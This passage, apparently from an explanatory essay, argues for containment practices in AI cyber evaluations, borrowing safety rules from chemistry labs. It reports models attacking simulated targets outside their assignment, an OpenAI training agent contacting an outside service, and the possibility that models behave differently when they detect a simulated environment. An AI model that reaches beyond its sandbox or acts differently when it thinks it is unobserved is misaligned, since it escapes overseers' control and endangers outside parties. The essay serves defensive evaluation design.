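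The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, studied the same danger but simulated the outside organisations, so nobody was exposed to it. Models sometimes attacked simulated targets outside their assignment. Even a rare tendency to do this is likely to show over hundreds of runs, so an evaluator planning that many should assume that the model will test the containment.

Both companies responded mainly by stopping work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Despite these steps, an agent in an OpenAI training run again contacted an outside service on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause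 other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools until it had further safeguards.

The chemist's rules carry over fairly directly. The hazard list should include contact with any outside system, even if it does no damage, because such contact warns of a larger event. Someone outside the team running the evaluation should watch the traffic at the boundary, and a single unexpected connection should stop every agent at once. The team should test agents with simulated outsiders before running any test connected to the real internet, just as a chemist tries a reaction with a few grams before filling a vessel.

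The surest containment is to have no outside connection, which is closer to the remote control at Los Alamos than to a shield. Evaluators then can't observe how a model would deal with live services, and the model may behave differently if it can tell that its surroundings are simulated. But they mostly want to know whether the model can find and exploit weaknesses, and they can learn much of that by testing it on practice systems with realistic weaknesses on an isolated network.
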